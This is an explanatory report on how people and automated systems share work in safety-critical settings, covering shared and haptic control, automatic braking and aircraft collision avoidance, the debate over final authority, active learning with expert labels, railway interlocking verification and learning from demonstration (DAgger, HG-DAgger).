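The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which took part in LOKI, classifies AI systems by how they share work with people:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Helps a person take in and analyse information |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | Helps a person choose a decision or action |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out assigned tasks under a person's direction and supervision |
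| 2B: collaboration | Works with a person towards a shared goal, with shared awareness and a changing division of tasks |
| 3: advanced automation | Makes decisions and acts with little or no human supervision |

The traffic density map in DLR's 2023 trial would fit level 1A, and the tool that proposed routes would fit level 1B. DIRC is closer to level 2B, because it acts on its own and can renegotiate who does what. A developer of such a system has to show that the person and the AI each know what the other is doing, as well as that the advice is good. EASA's 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2 but not yet level 3.

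Nuclear regulators are cautious about AI because a mistake in a plant can have very serious consequences. In 2024, the regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The principles tie scrutiny to how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. Software that searches maintenance records therefore needs much less evidence than software that controls a reactor.

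The principles also advise designers to plan for the AI to fail, because its failure rate is difficult to calculate. In a control room, the crew should therefore be able to run the plant safely without the adviser, and conventional protection systems should still shut down the reactor if both the adviser and the crew are wrong. Crews would also need to practise regularly without the adviser, or they could lose the skills they need when it fails.

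## Machines that share or override a person's control

Some machines act directly on the steering, brakes or flight controls instead of giving advice that the operator can ignore. Shared control means combining the commands of a person and a machine, or passing control between them continuously. Software can blend the two commands into one, or a motor can push on the wheel or stick so that the person feels the machine's input and can yield or resist. An emergency override leaves the person in charge until an accident is close, and then acts.

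### Blending two commands

The simplest way to blend commands is a weighted average:

u = αh + (1 − α)m

Here *h* is the person's command, *m* is the machine's, *u* is the command that the vehicle or robot carries out, and α is the person's share of control, from 0 to 1. If α is 0.7 and the driver steers 10° to the left while the machine steers straight ahead, the wheels turn 7° to the left.

Designers can make α depend on risk. For example, the person could have full control while a collision is more than 4 seconds away, and α could then fall linearly to zero at 1 second. Designers can also set α from the software's confidence in its prediction of the person's goal. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes why this is difficult. Cautious software helps only when it is very sure of the goal. If it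 acts with less certainty, it may help towards the wrong goal, and people then fight the assistance, which can add to their workload.

Averaging can fail even when both commands are sensible. If a driver steers 30° left to avoid an obstacle and the machine steers 30° right, equal shares of control send the car straight into the obstacle. If the car needs to turn at least 20° to get past, the blended command is safe only when one side has at least five sixths of the control. Setting α from risk doesn't solve this, because under the rule in the last paragraph, α would be in the dangerous range from 3.5 to 1.5 seconds before the collision, when the car needs to turn.

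Alternatively, a robot can help without first deciding which goal the person has. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, point out that software may not be able to predict a goal confidently until the person has nearly reached it. Their robot therefore chooses the movement with the lowest expected loss across all the possible goals. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the person wants object A and a 40% chance that they want object B. Heading straight for A wastes 4 seconds if they want B, an expected loss of 1.6 seconds. Moving between the two wastes 1 second either way, so the robot does that until the goal is clearer.

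The software uses an approximation because an exact solution would take too much computation. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) reports a user study in which people finished tasks faster and with less input than when the robot predicted one goal and blended its commands with theirs. But their opinions were mixed, because some disliked giving up control to save time.

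### Returning control when there is a choice

Oh and colleagues trained an arbiter, software that decides how much control each side gets, to follow the person when there are several reasonable options. For each possible goal, a program calculates the best direction for a robot arm and builds a probability distribution around it. It then adds up the distributions, weighting each by how likely its goal is. A single peak means the best directions are similar or one goal is much more likely than the others, so the robot should lead. Several peaks mean there is a choice to make, such as which way to go around an obstacle, and the person should make it.

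The arbiter learned this through reinforcement learning. It received a penalty for departing from the person's command when there were several peaks, and for departing from the robot's best command when there was only one. It gained 10 points for reaching the right object and lost 10 for hitting the obstacle.

The test used computer programs to simulate people. One simulated user always headed straight for the goal, even through the obstacle. With the arbiter, its successes rose from 11 to 13 out of 15 attempts, and its collisions fell from 7 to 2. Another user misjudged where the object was, and its successes rose from 3 to 8. Two users with random errors succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts with or without the arbiter.

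These results show that the idea can work, but the samples are small and the simulated users couldn't become annoyed or learn to rely on the robot. Oh et al. point out that assistance changes how people behave, so a test with real people could turn out quite differently.

### Feeling the machine's suggestion

With haptic shared control, the machine pushes on the same wheel or stick as the person. A simple version applies a torque proportional to the difference between the machine's target angle and the actual angle, like a spring. If the driver's arms also act like a spring, the wheel settles at

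θ = (k_h·θ_h + k_m·θ_m) / (k_h + k_m)

where θ_h and θ_m are the angles that driver and machine are aiming for, and k_h and k_m are how stiffly each holds the wheel. This is the same weighted average as before, with α = k_h/(k_h + k_m). A driver who holds the wheel three times as stiffly as the machine gets 75% of the control.

Drivers can change α themselves by tightening their grip, and they can feel a disagreement as soon as the wheel pulls the wrong way. But a drowsy driver may not respond to a gentle pull, and a strong pull may be hard to resist if the machine is wrong.

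Lane-keeping assistance often steers the vehicle gently back towards the lane. *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* describes one system that assumes it cannot directly observe the driver's intentions. A program proposes rules for when to intervene, checks them against written safety requirements and uses any counterexample to improve them. The check can show that the rules meet the requirements only if the model of the driver is accurate.

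Lane-keeping systems seem to have a small effect on real crashes. PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, studied 98 million vehicles and police crash reports from 16 states for *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). Cars that only warned drivers about leaving their lane did not have significantly fewer single-vehicle crashes off the road. Cars that could also steer to stay in their lane had about 4–5% fewer of these crashes, and 9–11% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. The data show which cars had the equipment, not whether it was switched on, so the benefit for people who use it may be larger.

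### When an override should act

An override must act while there is still enough room to avoid the accident. For a vehicle travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *b* after a delay *t*, the stopping distance is

d = v²/(2b) + vt

A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1,411 metres to stop, plus 89 metres for a two-second delay. A train protection system should therefore start braking about 1,500 metres before the stopping point, and earlier if it needs a safety margin.

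The braking rate is uncertain because wet leaves or ice can make rails slippery. If a system is set for 0.7 m/s² but the train brakes at only 0.5 m/s², the train will pass the stopping point at about 86 km/h. Designers can assume 0.5 m/s² for every journey, but the system will then brake 564 metres earlier than necessary on dry rails. This delays trains and reduces the number that can use the line.

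An additional problem with cars is that the driver may be planning to steer around an obstacle. The table's figures are based on a car that can brake at 8 m/s² or move 2 metres sideways with an acceleration of 5 m/s², and they exclude reaction times.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 12 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 25 m |
| 130 km/h | 82 m | 32 m |

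At 50 km/h, the car can wait to brake until swerving is almost impossible and still stop in time. At 100 km/h, it has to brake while the driver could still change lanes easily. If it waits until the last chance to swerve, it will hit the obstacle at nearly 70 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, but swerving distance grows only in proportion to speed, so the conflict between stopping in time and leaving the driver free to swerve gets worse on faster roads.

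Braking unnecessarily can also be dangerous. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports on a US investigation into 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks had braked automatically with nothing in the way. Some stopped completely in a traffic lane, where another vehicle could hit them from behind. Truck drivers have also blamed false braking on shadows from overpasses and on guardrails along curves.

### Automatic braking on roads and railways

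The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger than the evidence for lane-keeping. PARTS found that cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries. To allow for differences in how much people drive, the analysts compared these crashes with others that the equipment couldn't affect. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists had a much smaller effect, reducing injury crashes involving them by 8.5%.

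Every car with automatic braking in the study also had a collision warning, so some of the 49.1% may come from drivers who heard the warning and braked themselves. The study measures the combined effect of the two systems, which is what matters to buyers, but it can't show how much automatic braking adds.

The systems are getting better. In PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), they reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023. Lighter cars also had about 4% fewer of these crashes for every 1,000 pounds less weight, so the results for cars may not apply to heavy trucks.

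A 2024 US rule on automatic emergency braking would require more than many current cars can do. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in the dark, and brake automatically at speeds up to 90 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed in November 2026 to move the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

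Train protection has an easier task than automatic braking in cars. Trains can't swerve, and the system usually has the speed limits and the next stopping point in advance, so it doesn't have to recognise an obstacle. It calculates the highest speed at which the train can still stop in time, warns the driver if the train gets close to that speed, and brakes if the driver doesn't. But it works only where the railway has installed it. In 2013, a train entered a curve near Santiago de Compostela in Spain at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing about 80 people. The line's continuous speed supervision didn't cover the curve.

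### Automatic protection in aircraft

TCAS, the airliner warning system involved in the Überlingen collision, usually tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft are 15 to 35 seconds from their closest approach. The pilots normally carry out the manoeuvre themselves, so the instructions are technically advisory, but the pilots have almost no time to question them. The collisions TCAS has prevented are hard to count because many of the aircraft would have missed each other anyway.

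Its successor, ACAS X, looks up each decision in a table that engineers compute in advance. For every situation *s* and possible instruction *a*, the table contains an expected cost:

J(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min J(s′, a′)

The sum covers the situations *s′* that might follow, weighted by their probabilities, and assumes that the system chooses the lowest-cost instruction *a′* in each. This resembles the Q value in reinforcement learning, except that it adds up costs instead of rewards and comes from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. In flight, the system estimates the current situation and chooses the instruction with the lowest cost.

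Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a collision and 10 to an alert. If the risk of a collision is 0.4% without an alert and 0.01% with an instruction to climb, the expected penalty is 40 points without the alert and 11 with it, so the system tells the pilots to climb. If the risk without an alert were only 0.05%, the expected penalty without one would be 5 points, and the system would wait. The table makes the balance between early and late alerts explicit, but a wrong assumption about how quickly pilots respond would affect many of its entries.

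Automatic ground-collision avoidance, used in F-16 fighter jets, takes over the controls. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and waits until almost the last moment to act, so that it doesn't interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose. If the pilot still hasn't pulled up, it rolls the wings level and climbs, then returns control. In 2016, it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after the pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn.

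Garmin's Autoland can take over for the rest of a flight. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops using the controls or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces its plans by radio, lands, and shuts down the engines. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use in a real emergency.

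On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 lost cabin pressure over Colorado with two pilots on board. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), both put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. Garmin's Autoland system had started by itself, and they let it continue because of the icing, cloud, mountains and unexplained pressure loss. The aircraft landed safely. This is encouraging, but one success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that worked only half the time would have had a 50% chance of the same record.

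### Who should have the final say

At Überlingen, where 71 people died in a midair collision, the controller told one crew to descend a few seconds before their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, signaled them to climb. He didn't know about the TCAS instructions, and TCAS didn't take his into account. Either plan could have separated the aircraft, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both descended. A driver and a machine sharing control of a car can fail in a similar way if they try to steer around an obstacle in opposite directions and hit it.

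The accident supports giving the machine priority in this narrow situation, because TCAS had more precise information about the vertical gap and the two aircraft's systems had coordinated their instructions. It also supports having clear rules, since the airlines' and manufacturers' guidance on such conflicts was inconsistent. A near-collision over Japan the year before had involved the same kind of conflict.

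The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, show the danger of letting software override pilots. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high. Pilots could counter this with a switch, but MCAS could start again a few seconds after they let go. In the first accident, the Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before the crash. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In the second, the Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor that MCAS used, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

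The pilots formally had final authority in both cases because they could disconnect the motor, but to do so they had to recognise the fault among several alarms, remember the right procedure and carry it out in time. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a high nose angle, and can't push harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

People who favour human authority argue that a machine may not detect that its own sensors are wrong, that crews can deal with situations its designers never considered, and that crews are responsible for the outcome. Those who favour machine authority argue that a person may be unconscious, too slow, or badly informed, as the crew over Überlingen was. They add that if people can cancel an override, someone who panics could do so when they most need it. The US braking rule is consistent with this second view.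 According to BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*, it doesn't allow drivers to switch automatic braking off, with narrow exceptions for law enforcement.

Letting a machine override a person is easiest to justify when the danger is easy to measure, the person has no time to respond, and a false alarm does little harm. Automatic braking at low speed meets these conditions fairly well. The original MCAS did not, because one faulty sensor could cause it to repeat a dangerous action. Override systems should therefore check their sensors against each other and limit how hard and how long they act. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, NHTSA's 2026 proposal also includes tests of whether a braking system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver.

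A person with final authority doesn't have to take over every task at once. The King Air's operator described Autoland as "all-or-nothing", so it kept announcing "pilot incapacitation" while both pilots were awake. They could have taken back control of the whole aircraft, but they had good reasons not to. A better design would let a conscious crew correct the message or choose another airport while the software kept flying.

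## Labels, corrections and checks supplied by experts

Besides labelling training data, people correct machines' conclusions and check their proposals, sometimes while the system is already in use.

### Why labels for rare faults are expensive

A factory can photograph every part it makes, but someone has to decide which photographs show a defect. Suppose 1 part in 200 is defective and an inspector needs 10 seconds per image. To find 100 defective parts in randomly chosen images, the inspector would have to look at about 20,000 images, which would take 56 hours. Nearly all would show good parts, and after the first few thousand, most would improve the model very little.

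Active learning uses the expert's time more selectively. Engineers train a model on a small set of labelled images and use it to estimate the probability that each unlabelled image shows a defect. A program picks the images the model is least certain about, and an inspector labels them. The engineers then retrain the model with the new labels and repeat the process until the inspector's time runs out or the model stops improving on a separate test set.

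A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Here *p* is the estimated probability of a defect. Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when *p* is 0.5. Suppose the model has scored three parts:

| Probability of a defect | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 bits |
| 0.48 | 1.00 bits |
| 0.90 | 0.47 bits |

The program sends the part at 0.48 to the inspector because labels for the other two would probably just confirm the model's predictions. If the inspector finds that the part's suspicious mark is only a shadow, the retrained model may also give lower probabilities to other parts with similar shadows. The factory should still take the part at 0.90 off the line, even though its label would improve the model less.

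### Faults that the model confidently misses

Suppose a worn mould starts to leave a new kind of crack in 1 part in 100. The model's training data included no such cracks, and the model gives these parts a defect probability of 0.02. Other parts will nearly always be closer to 0.5 and go to the inspector first, so the inspector may never see a cracked one, and retraining won't correct the error.

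Random checks of parts that the model has passed can find such faults. If 1 in 100 of these parts has the crack, an inspector who checks 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 raises the chance to 95%. If only 1 in 1,000 has it, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Random checks also give a fair estimate of how often the model misses defects. The labels from active learning can't do this directly, because they come mostly from difficult cases. The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) cites a method that combines active and random labelling for data that change over time.

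Another option is to choose parts that differ from each other and from those already labelled. *Ocean Data Quality Assessment through Outlier Detection-enhanced Active Learning* (2023) describes a related method for finding faulty ocean measurements. It started with the measurements that looked most unusual, and 3 of the top 100 were errors. That is a low yield, but 100 random measurements would probably include no errors if only 1 in 1,000 were wrong.

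With 100 selected labels, four classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, rose by between 47% and 466%. Large percentage increases can be misleading when the starting score is low. A 466% increase from 0.1, for example, gives a score of only 0.57. According to the paper, the classifiers still performed poorly when errors were very rare.

Some active learning methods handle rare cases much better than others. *Data-efficient Online Classification with Siamese Networks and Active Learning* (2020) compared two methods that could request labels for 5% of the data. The slower method caught up after 4,000 to 5,000 steps when the categories were equally common, but it was still significantly worse after 5,000 steps when one category was rare.

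### Inspecting shavers and air vents

Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023), in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, applied these ideas to factory inspection. Philips supplied images of decorative caps for shaving heads, toothbrush shafts, and logos printed on shavers. The Portuguese company Iber-Oleff supplied images of car air vents, in which the software had to check whether small parts were present and correctly assembled.

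In one proposed system, the software accepts or rejects a part automatically if its confidence is high enough, and sends uncertain cases to an inspector. It can also highlight areas of the image that may contain a defect. The highlighting may save the inspector time, but it could draw attention away from a defect elsewhere.

The experiments confirmed that active learning can reduce the number of labels needed. How much work it saved depended on the product, the available images and the rule for choosing which images to label, so a factory can't assume it will get the reduction reported for another product. Using highlighted images as additional input also improved the classifiers.

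Different models can give the same part very different scores. Rožanec and colleagues therefore recommend calibration, which adjusts the scores to match how often parts are defective. Without it, an automatic acceptance threshold that is safe with one model may let through too many defects with another.

### Assessing a submersible during a dive

Software can use sensor data to warn a submersible's crew that conditions are becoming unsafe. Labels from earlier in the dive may no longer apply, because what counts as safe changes with depth. Engineers call this kind of change concept drift.

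Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Online Active Broad Learning Approach for Real-Time Safety Assessment*, proposed a model that updates during operation and a rule for choosing which readings an expert should label. According to *Real-time Safety Assessment of Dynamic Systems in Non-stationary Environments* (2023), such systems may request labels at critical moments, such as when drift occurs. However, the crew may be busiest at those moments.

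Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *PB-OEL* that active learning selects ambiguous situations for experts to label, where even experts find it hard to name the exact safety level. Their system therefore proposes a label ("safe", "generally safe" or "unsafe"), and the expert usually only has to confirm or reject it.

A rejection is harder to learn from because it doesn't reveal the correct level. Suppose a neural network gives scores of 0.6 to "safe", 0.3 to "generally safe" and 0.1 to "unsafe", and the expert rejects "safe". The program then trains the network towards scores of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. This makes "safe" less likely for similar readings without favouring either alternative.

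The system combines ten such networks and gives more weight to those that support correct answers. When the expert confirms an answer, each network receives a credit of

r = c / p

where *c* is the network's confidence in that answer and *p* is the probability with which the combined system chose it. A network with a confidence of 0.6 gets a credit of 0.75 if *p* was 0.8, but 3 if *p* was only 0.2. Dividing by *p* makes up for the fact that the system rarely tries unlikely answers. If the expert rejects the answer, the credit is zero.

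The system chooses its answers partly at random, so it sometimes tests a less likely one. This helps it learn, but a display for the crew should always show the most likely level.

For a simpler version of the method, Hu and colleagues prove that its expected accuracy falls short of the best single network's by at most

2·√(B·K·ln N / T)

where *K* is the number of safety levels, *N* the number of networks and *T* the number of readings. *B* is about 1.72 if the expert only confirms or rejects answers, and 0.04 if the expert always names the correct level. With 3 levels, 10 networks and 30,000 readings, the maximum shortfall is 4 percentage points in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The guarantee is of little use if all ten networks are poor.

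The test used data from 24 sensors on the Chinese submersible *Jiaolong*, recorded during a dive on 19 March 2017. The table compares the method's accuracy with the best of six existing methods. The first column shows how often the system received the correct level instead of a yes or no.

| Readings with a full label | Hu and colleagues | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.7% | 73.3% |
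| 1% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| 5% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 60% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| 100% | 99.2% | 99.0% |

The method has a large advantage only when there are almost no full labels. Part of this advantage comes from the methods chosen for comparison, since most existing methods of this type assume that the correct label becomes available. Combining ten networks also helped considerably, since a single network with the penalty for rejected answers and a drift detector reached 82.2% without full labels.

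The 0% row still requires a lot of human work, because every reading needs a yes or no. At two seconds each, 30,000 answers would take nearly 17 hours. A "yes" also confirms the proposed level, so it effectively gives the system a full label. Checking may be easier than labelling from scratch, but the test used recorded labels instead of live experts, so it couldn't measure how much easier.

Unsafe readings are also common in this dataset. *Lite-RVFL* (2025), which uses data from the same dive, counts 10,512 unsafe samples out of 30,000, or 35%. The results therefore don't show whether the method would detect a rare danger, though they are good evidence that it can cope with changing conditions on this dive. Accuracy also treats all errors alike, although mistaking "unsafe" for "safe" is much worse than the reverse.

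### Correcting a model of alarms

Experts can correct a machine's explanation of a fault as well as its labels. *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* describes a system for alarm floods, which it defines as more than ten errors per minute. The software learns a Bayesian network from past alarms and uses it to infer the root cause of the current flood. Operators can then mark the suggested cause as right or wrong, or edit the network directly. The software uses both kinds of feedback the next time it builds the network.

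Direct editing is useful because alarms that occur together don't necessarily cause each other. Two pumps may trip within seconds of each other because they share a power supply, and the software might wrongly add a causal link from the first pump's failure to the second's. An engineer who knows the wiring can delete that link. The program keeps lists of required and forbidden links, so the error won't return in the next version of the model.

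Marking a cause as right or wrong takes less expertise, but it can give the model incorrect feedback. If an operator replaces a valve and the alarms stop, the valve looks like the cause, even if another fault cleared at the same time. Engineers should therefore confirm the cause through inspection or tests before the software relies on the operator's feedback.

The developers had built a prototype but had not formally evaluated it, so it isn't clear whether the feedback improved the diagnoses. The iREDUCE project continues research on alarm floods in energy and traffic systems. Its paper *Intelligent Interdependence-driven Alarmflood-Reduction in Critical Infrastructures* presented a research roadmap and preliminary results in 2025.

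### Checking how railway signals can behave

Engineers can verify mathematically that a railway's interlocking program never allows a dangerous combination of signals and points. But a common method, inductive verification, may also consider combinations that the program can never reach from its starting state. This produces false alarms that engineers have to investigate by hand.

An invariant is a property that holds in every state the program can reach. Engineers can use invariants to exclude impossible states from the check. Lloyd-Roberts, James and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Railway Safety*, worked with Siemens Mobility to develop a tool that helps find invariants. A reinforcement learning program explores the interlocking software by changing its inputs. It receives rewards for reaching new states and penalties for returning to states it has already visited.

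The tool then displays the states as a coloured grid and calculates how closely each pair of variables is related. In a program for a pedestrian crossing, for example, the variables for the crossing signal and the sound for pedestrians always had the same value. The measure of this relation is the phi coefficient:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here *a* is the number of states in which both variables are on, *d* is the number in which both are off, and *b* and *c* are the numbers in which only one is on. A value of 1 means the variables always match, and −1 means they are always opposite.

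Lloyd-Roberts and colleagues call a perfect relation a true invariant if the program has explored every reachable state, and a believed invariant if it hasn't. They call a nearly perfect relation a candidate invariant. Suppose both variables are on in 30 states, both are off in 69, and only one of them is on in one state. Then φ is about 0.98, and an engineer can check whether the one exception is a programming error or intended.

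Using a believed invariant can hide a real fault from the safety check if the exploration missed a reachable state that breaks the invariant. Large programs are hard to explore completely, since even 50 on–off variables have over a quadrillion possible combinations, though many may be unreachable. Engineers should therefore prove a believed invariant before they rely on it.

In a focus group, signalling engineers could use the tool's displays to explore candidate invariants for checking the interlocking. They also used their knowledge of railways to suggest improvements to the tool's machine learning. However, a focus group can't show whether engineers find valid invariants faster with the tool.

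Iliasov, Laibinis and Romanovsky (2023) report in *The SafeCap trajectory* that they have used their tool for mathematically checking interlocking programs on a large number of commercial signalling projects. In *Safety Invariant Engineering for Interlocking Verification*, they explain that engineers need to know exactly how the properties they check relate to safety standards. A correct proof is of little use if it covers the wrong property. False alarms remain a problem, and Lloyd-Roberts, Pantekis and colleagues (2025) continue the search for invariants at a larger scale in *Scaling Invariant Generation Using State Space Embeddings and GPU Streaming*.

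### When the experts are wrong

Label errors do the most damage when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 parts are defective, and an inspector recognises 95 of them but also marks 1% of the good parts as defective. That adds 99 false labels, so more than half of the examples labelled defective show good parts. A second inspector can remove most of these errors by checking only the 194 parts marked defective. Finding the five missed defects is much harder, because they are among the 9,806 parts marked good.

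Several inspectors can also label the same part. If three inspectors are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. The benefit is smaller if they all learned the same bad rule or looked at the same blurred image. Disagreement is also useful, since it may mean the definition of a defect is unclear.

A simple majority can be wrong when some experts are much better than others. Suppose one expert who is right 95% of the time says a part is defective, while two who are each right 70% of the time say it is good. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the experts' errors are independent, the odds of a defect are

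(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70)² ≈ 3.5

or a probability of about 78%. The program should therefore side with the better expert, provided that it has good estimates of everyone's accuracy.

An inspector's accuracy can change during a shift. Rožanec and colleagues report that people labelled images less accurately over time, and attribute this to fatigue. They suggest mixing in artificial images with known answers to measure an inspector's accuracy. But if an inspector gets 45 of 50 such images right, the 90% estimate is still uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. Artificial defects may also be easier to recognise than real ones.

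Active learning can make labelling more tiring and more error-prone, because it removes the easy cases. An inspector who is right on 98% of ordinary parts but only 75% of borderline ones will give many more wrong labels if nearly every image is borderline. Designers can let inspectors answer "unsure", send those images to a colleague for a second opinion, and mix in some easier images.

Hindsight can bias experts' labels. Experts who know that a pump failed at noon may label the readings from 11:30 as "unsafe", although nobody could have recognised the danger at the time. A model trained on such labels may learn to sound alarms during normal operation. Reviewers can reduce this bias by labelling a mix of recordings from before failures and from uneventful periods, without seeing what happened next.

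Automation bias can also lead people to accept wrong labels that a machine proposes. A good audit would therefore have experts label a random sample without seeing the machine's labels, then compare the two sets of labels. If experts agree with the machine far more often when they can see its labels, part of that agreement probably comes from automation bias.

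## Teaching machines by demonstration

In teaching by demonstration, a person does a whole task while a machine records it, and software learns a policy from the recording. This differs from labeling, where an expert answers one question about one image or reading. Demonstration helps with skills that people can perform but can't easily write down as rules, such as pushing a plug into a socket.

### Recording a demonstration

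A worker can teach a robot arm a task by guiding it through the motions by hand. The arm measures its own joint angles, so the recording fits the robot exactly, but the worker's hands may block the camera's view. With teleoperation, a person moves the robot from a distance, and the cameras record the kind of scene the robot will later work in. Engineers can also film people doing the job normally. This is cheap, but the software has to translate hand movements into gripper movements, and video doesn't show how hard someone pushes. Demonstrations are easiest to collect from cars, because they can log the driver's steering and speed on any trip.

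The software then pairs the situation at each moment of the recording with the action the person took. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) described each driving situation with seven numbers: the car's position, direction and speed, its distance from each edge of the lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each of two lanes. Each action was a steering angle and a speed.

A robot that receives 50 commands a second produces 30,000 such pairs in ten minutes, but neighbouring pairs are nearly identical, so they contain much less information than 30,000 distinct pairs would. The person may also react to something the recording leaves out. If a driver slows down because a pedestrian at the kerb looks distracted, the seven numbers don't include the reason.

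### Behaviour cloning and its errors

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning in which a policy learns to predict the person's action from the situation. To learn steering, training might minimise the average squared difference between the policy's steering angle and the driver's.

Learning from demonstrations is difficult because the policy's actions affect which situations come next. Drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings contain few examples of a car half a metre off course. If a small steering error takes the car there, the policy has few similar examples to copy, and its next error is likely to be larger.

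More recordings of good driving don't necessarily help a machine learn to drive. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) recorded a person steering in a racing game with a track that floats in space. A policy trained to copy the person kept falling off the track, and extra laps made no difference because they were all so similar. In a Super Mario game, the policy copied a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. It often got stuck against obstacles because no demonstration included that situation.

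There is a mathematical limit on this damage. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and let *ε* be the probability that the policy makes a mistake in a situation the expert would meet. If a bad step costs at most 1, the policy's expected extra cost compared with the expert is at most

T²ε

Roughly, there are Tε chances of a first mistake, and each one can spoil up to T steps. Ross and colleagues show that the limit is lower if the policy also learns the expert's answers for the situations it gets into itself:

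uTε

Here *ε* is the error rate in those situations, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The table assumes five steering decisions a second, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 in both cases, and a *u* of 5.

| Length of drive | Steps | Limit for cloning | Limit with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 2 minutes | 600 | 36 | 0.3 |
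| 4 minutes | 1,200 | 144 | 0.6 |

Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the first limit but only doubles the second. Both limits are worst cases, and using the same *ε* for both probably overstates the benefit of corrections, because accuracy is harder to achieve in unusual situations. If recovery from a mistake is impossible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. Corrections therefore help most when a skilled person could get back on course within a few steps.

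The first limit also depends on counting each action as right or wrong, whereas a steering angle is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors in such continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If a deviation of 1 millimetre grew by 10% at each step, it would reach about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100. The same paper shows that cloning avoids this problem if the demonstrations are spread out enough, which is a good reason to record some runs from bad starting positions as well as perfect runs.

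### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect the missing examples. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the software trains a policy. The policy then attempts the task, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it reaches. The software adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. At the end, engineers keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

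In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. The theoretical guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, which could mean hundreds or thousands, so the method did better here than the theory guarantees.

DAgger is awkward when the expert is a person. In its simplest form, the driver turns a wheel that has no effect on the car. In another form, the car follows either the driver's command or the policy's at each step, chosen by a weighted coin toss. Kelly and colleagues argue that this makes the steering seem to lag, so drivers may overcorrect and give worse examples. In both forms, a half-trained policy at least partly controls a real car.

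### Letting the driver decide when to take over

HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, lets the driver decide when to take over. The policy drives until the driver sees it getting into danger. The driver then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only these recoveries become new training data. In some other methods, a supervisor only blocks dangerous actions while the machine learns by trial and error.

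The method also estimates how much the policy can be trusted in each situation. The policy is a group of neural networks, and doubt is high when their commands differ:

d = √(v₁² + v₂²)

Here v₁ is the variance of their steering commands and v₂ the variance of their speeds. The software records the doubt whenever the driver takes over. It sets a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values (the last ten after 40 takeovers, for example), because the later policies are most like the finished one.

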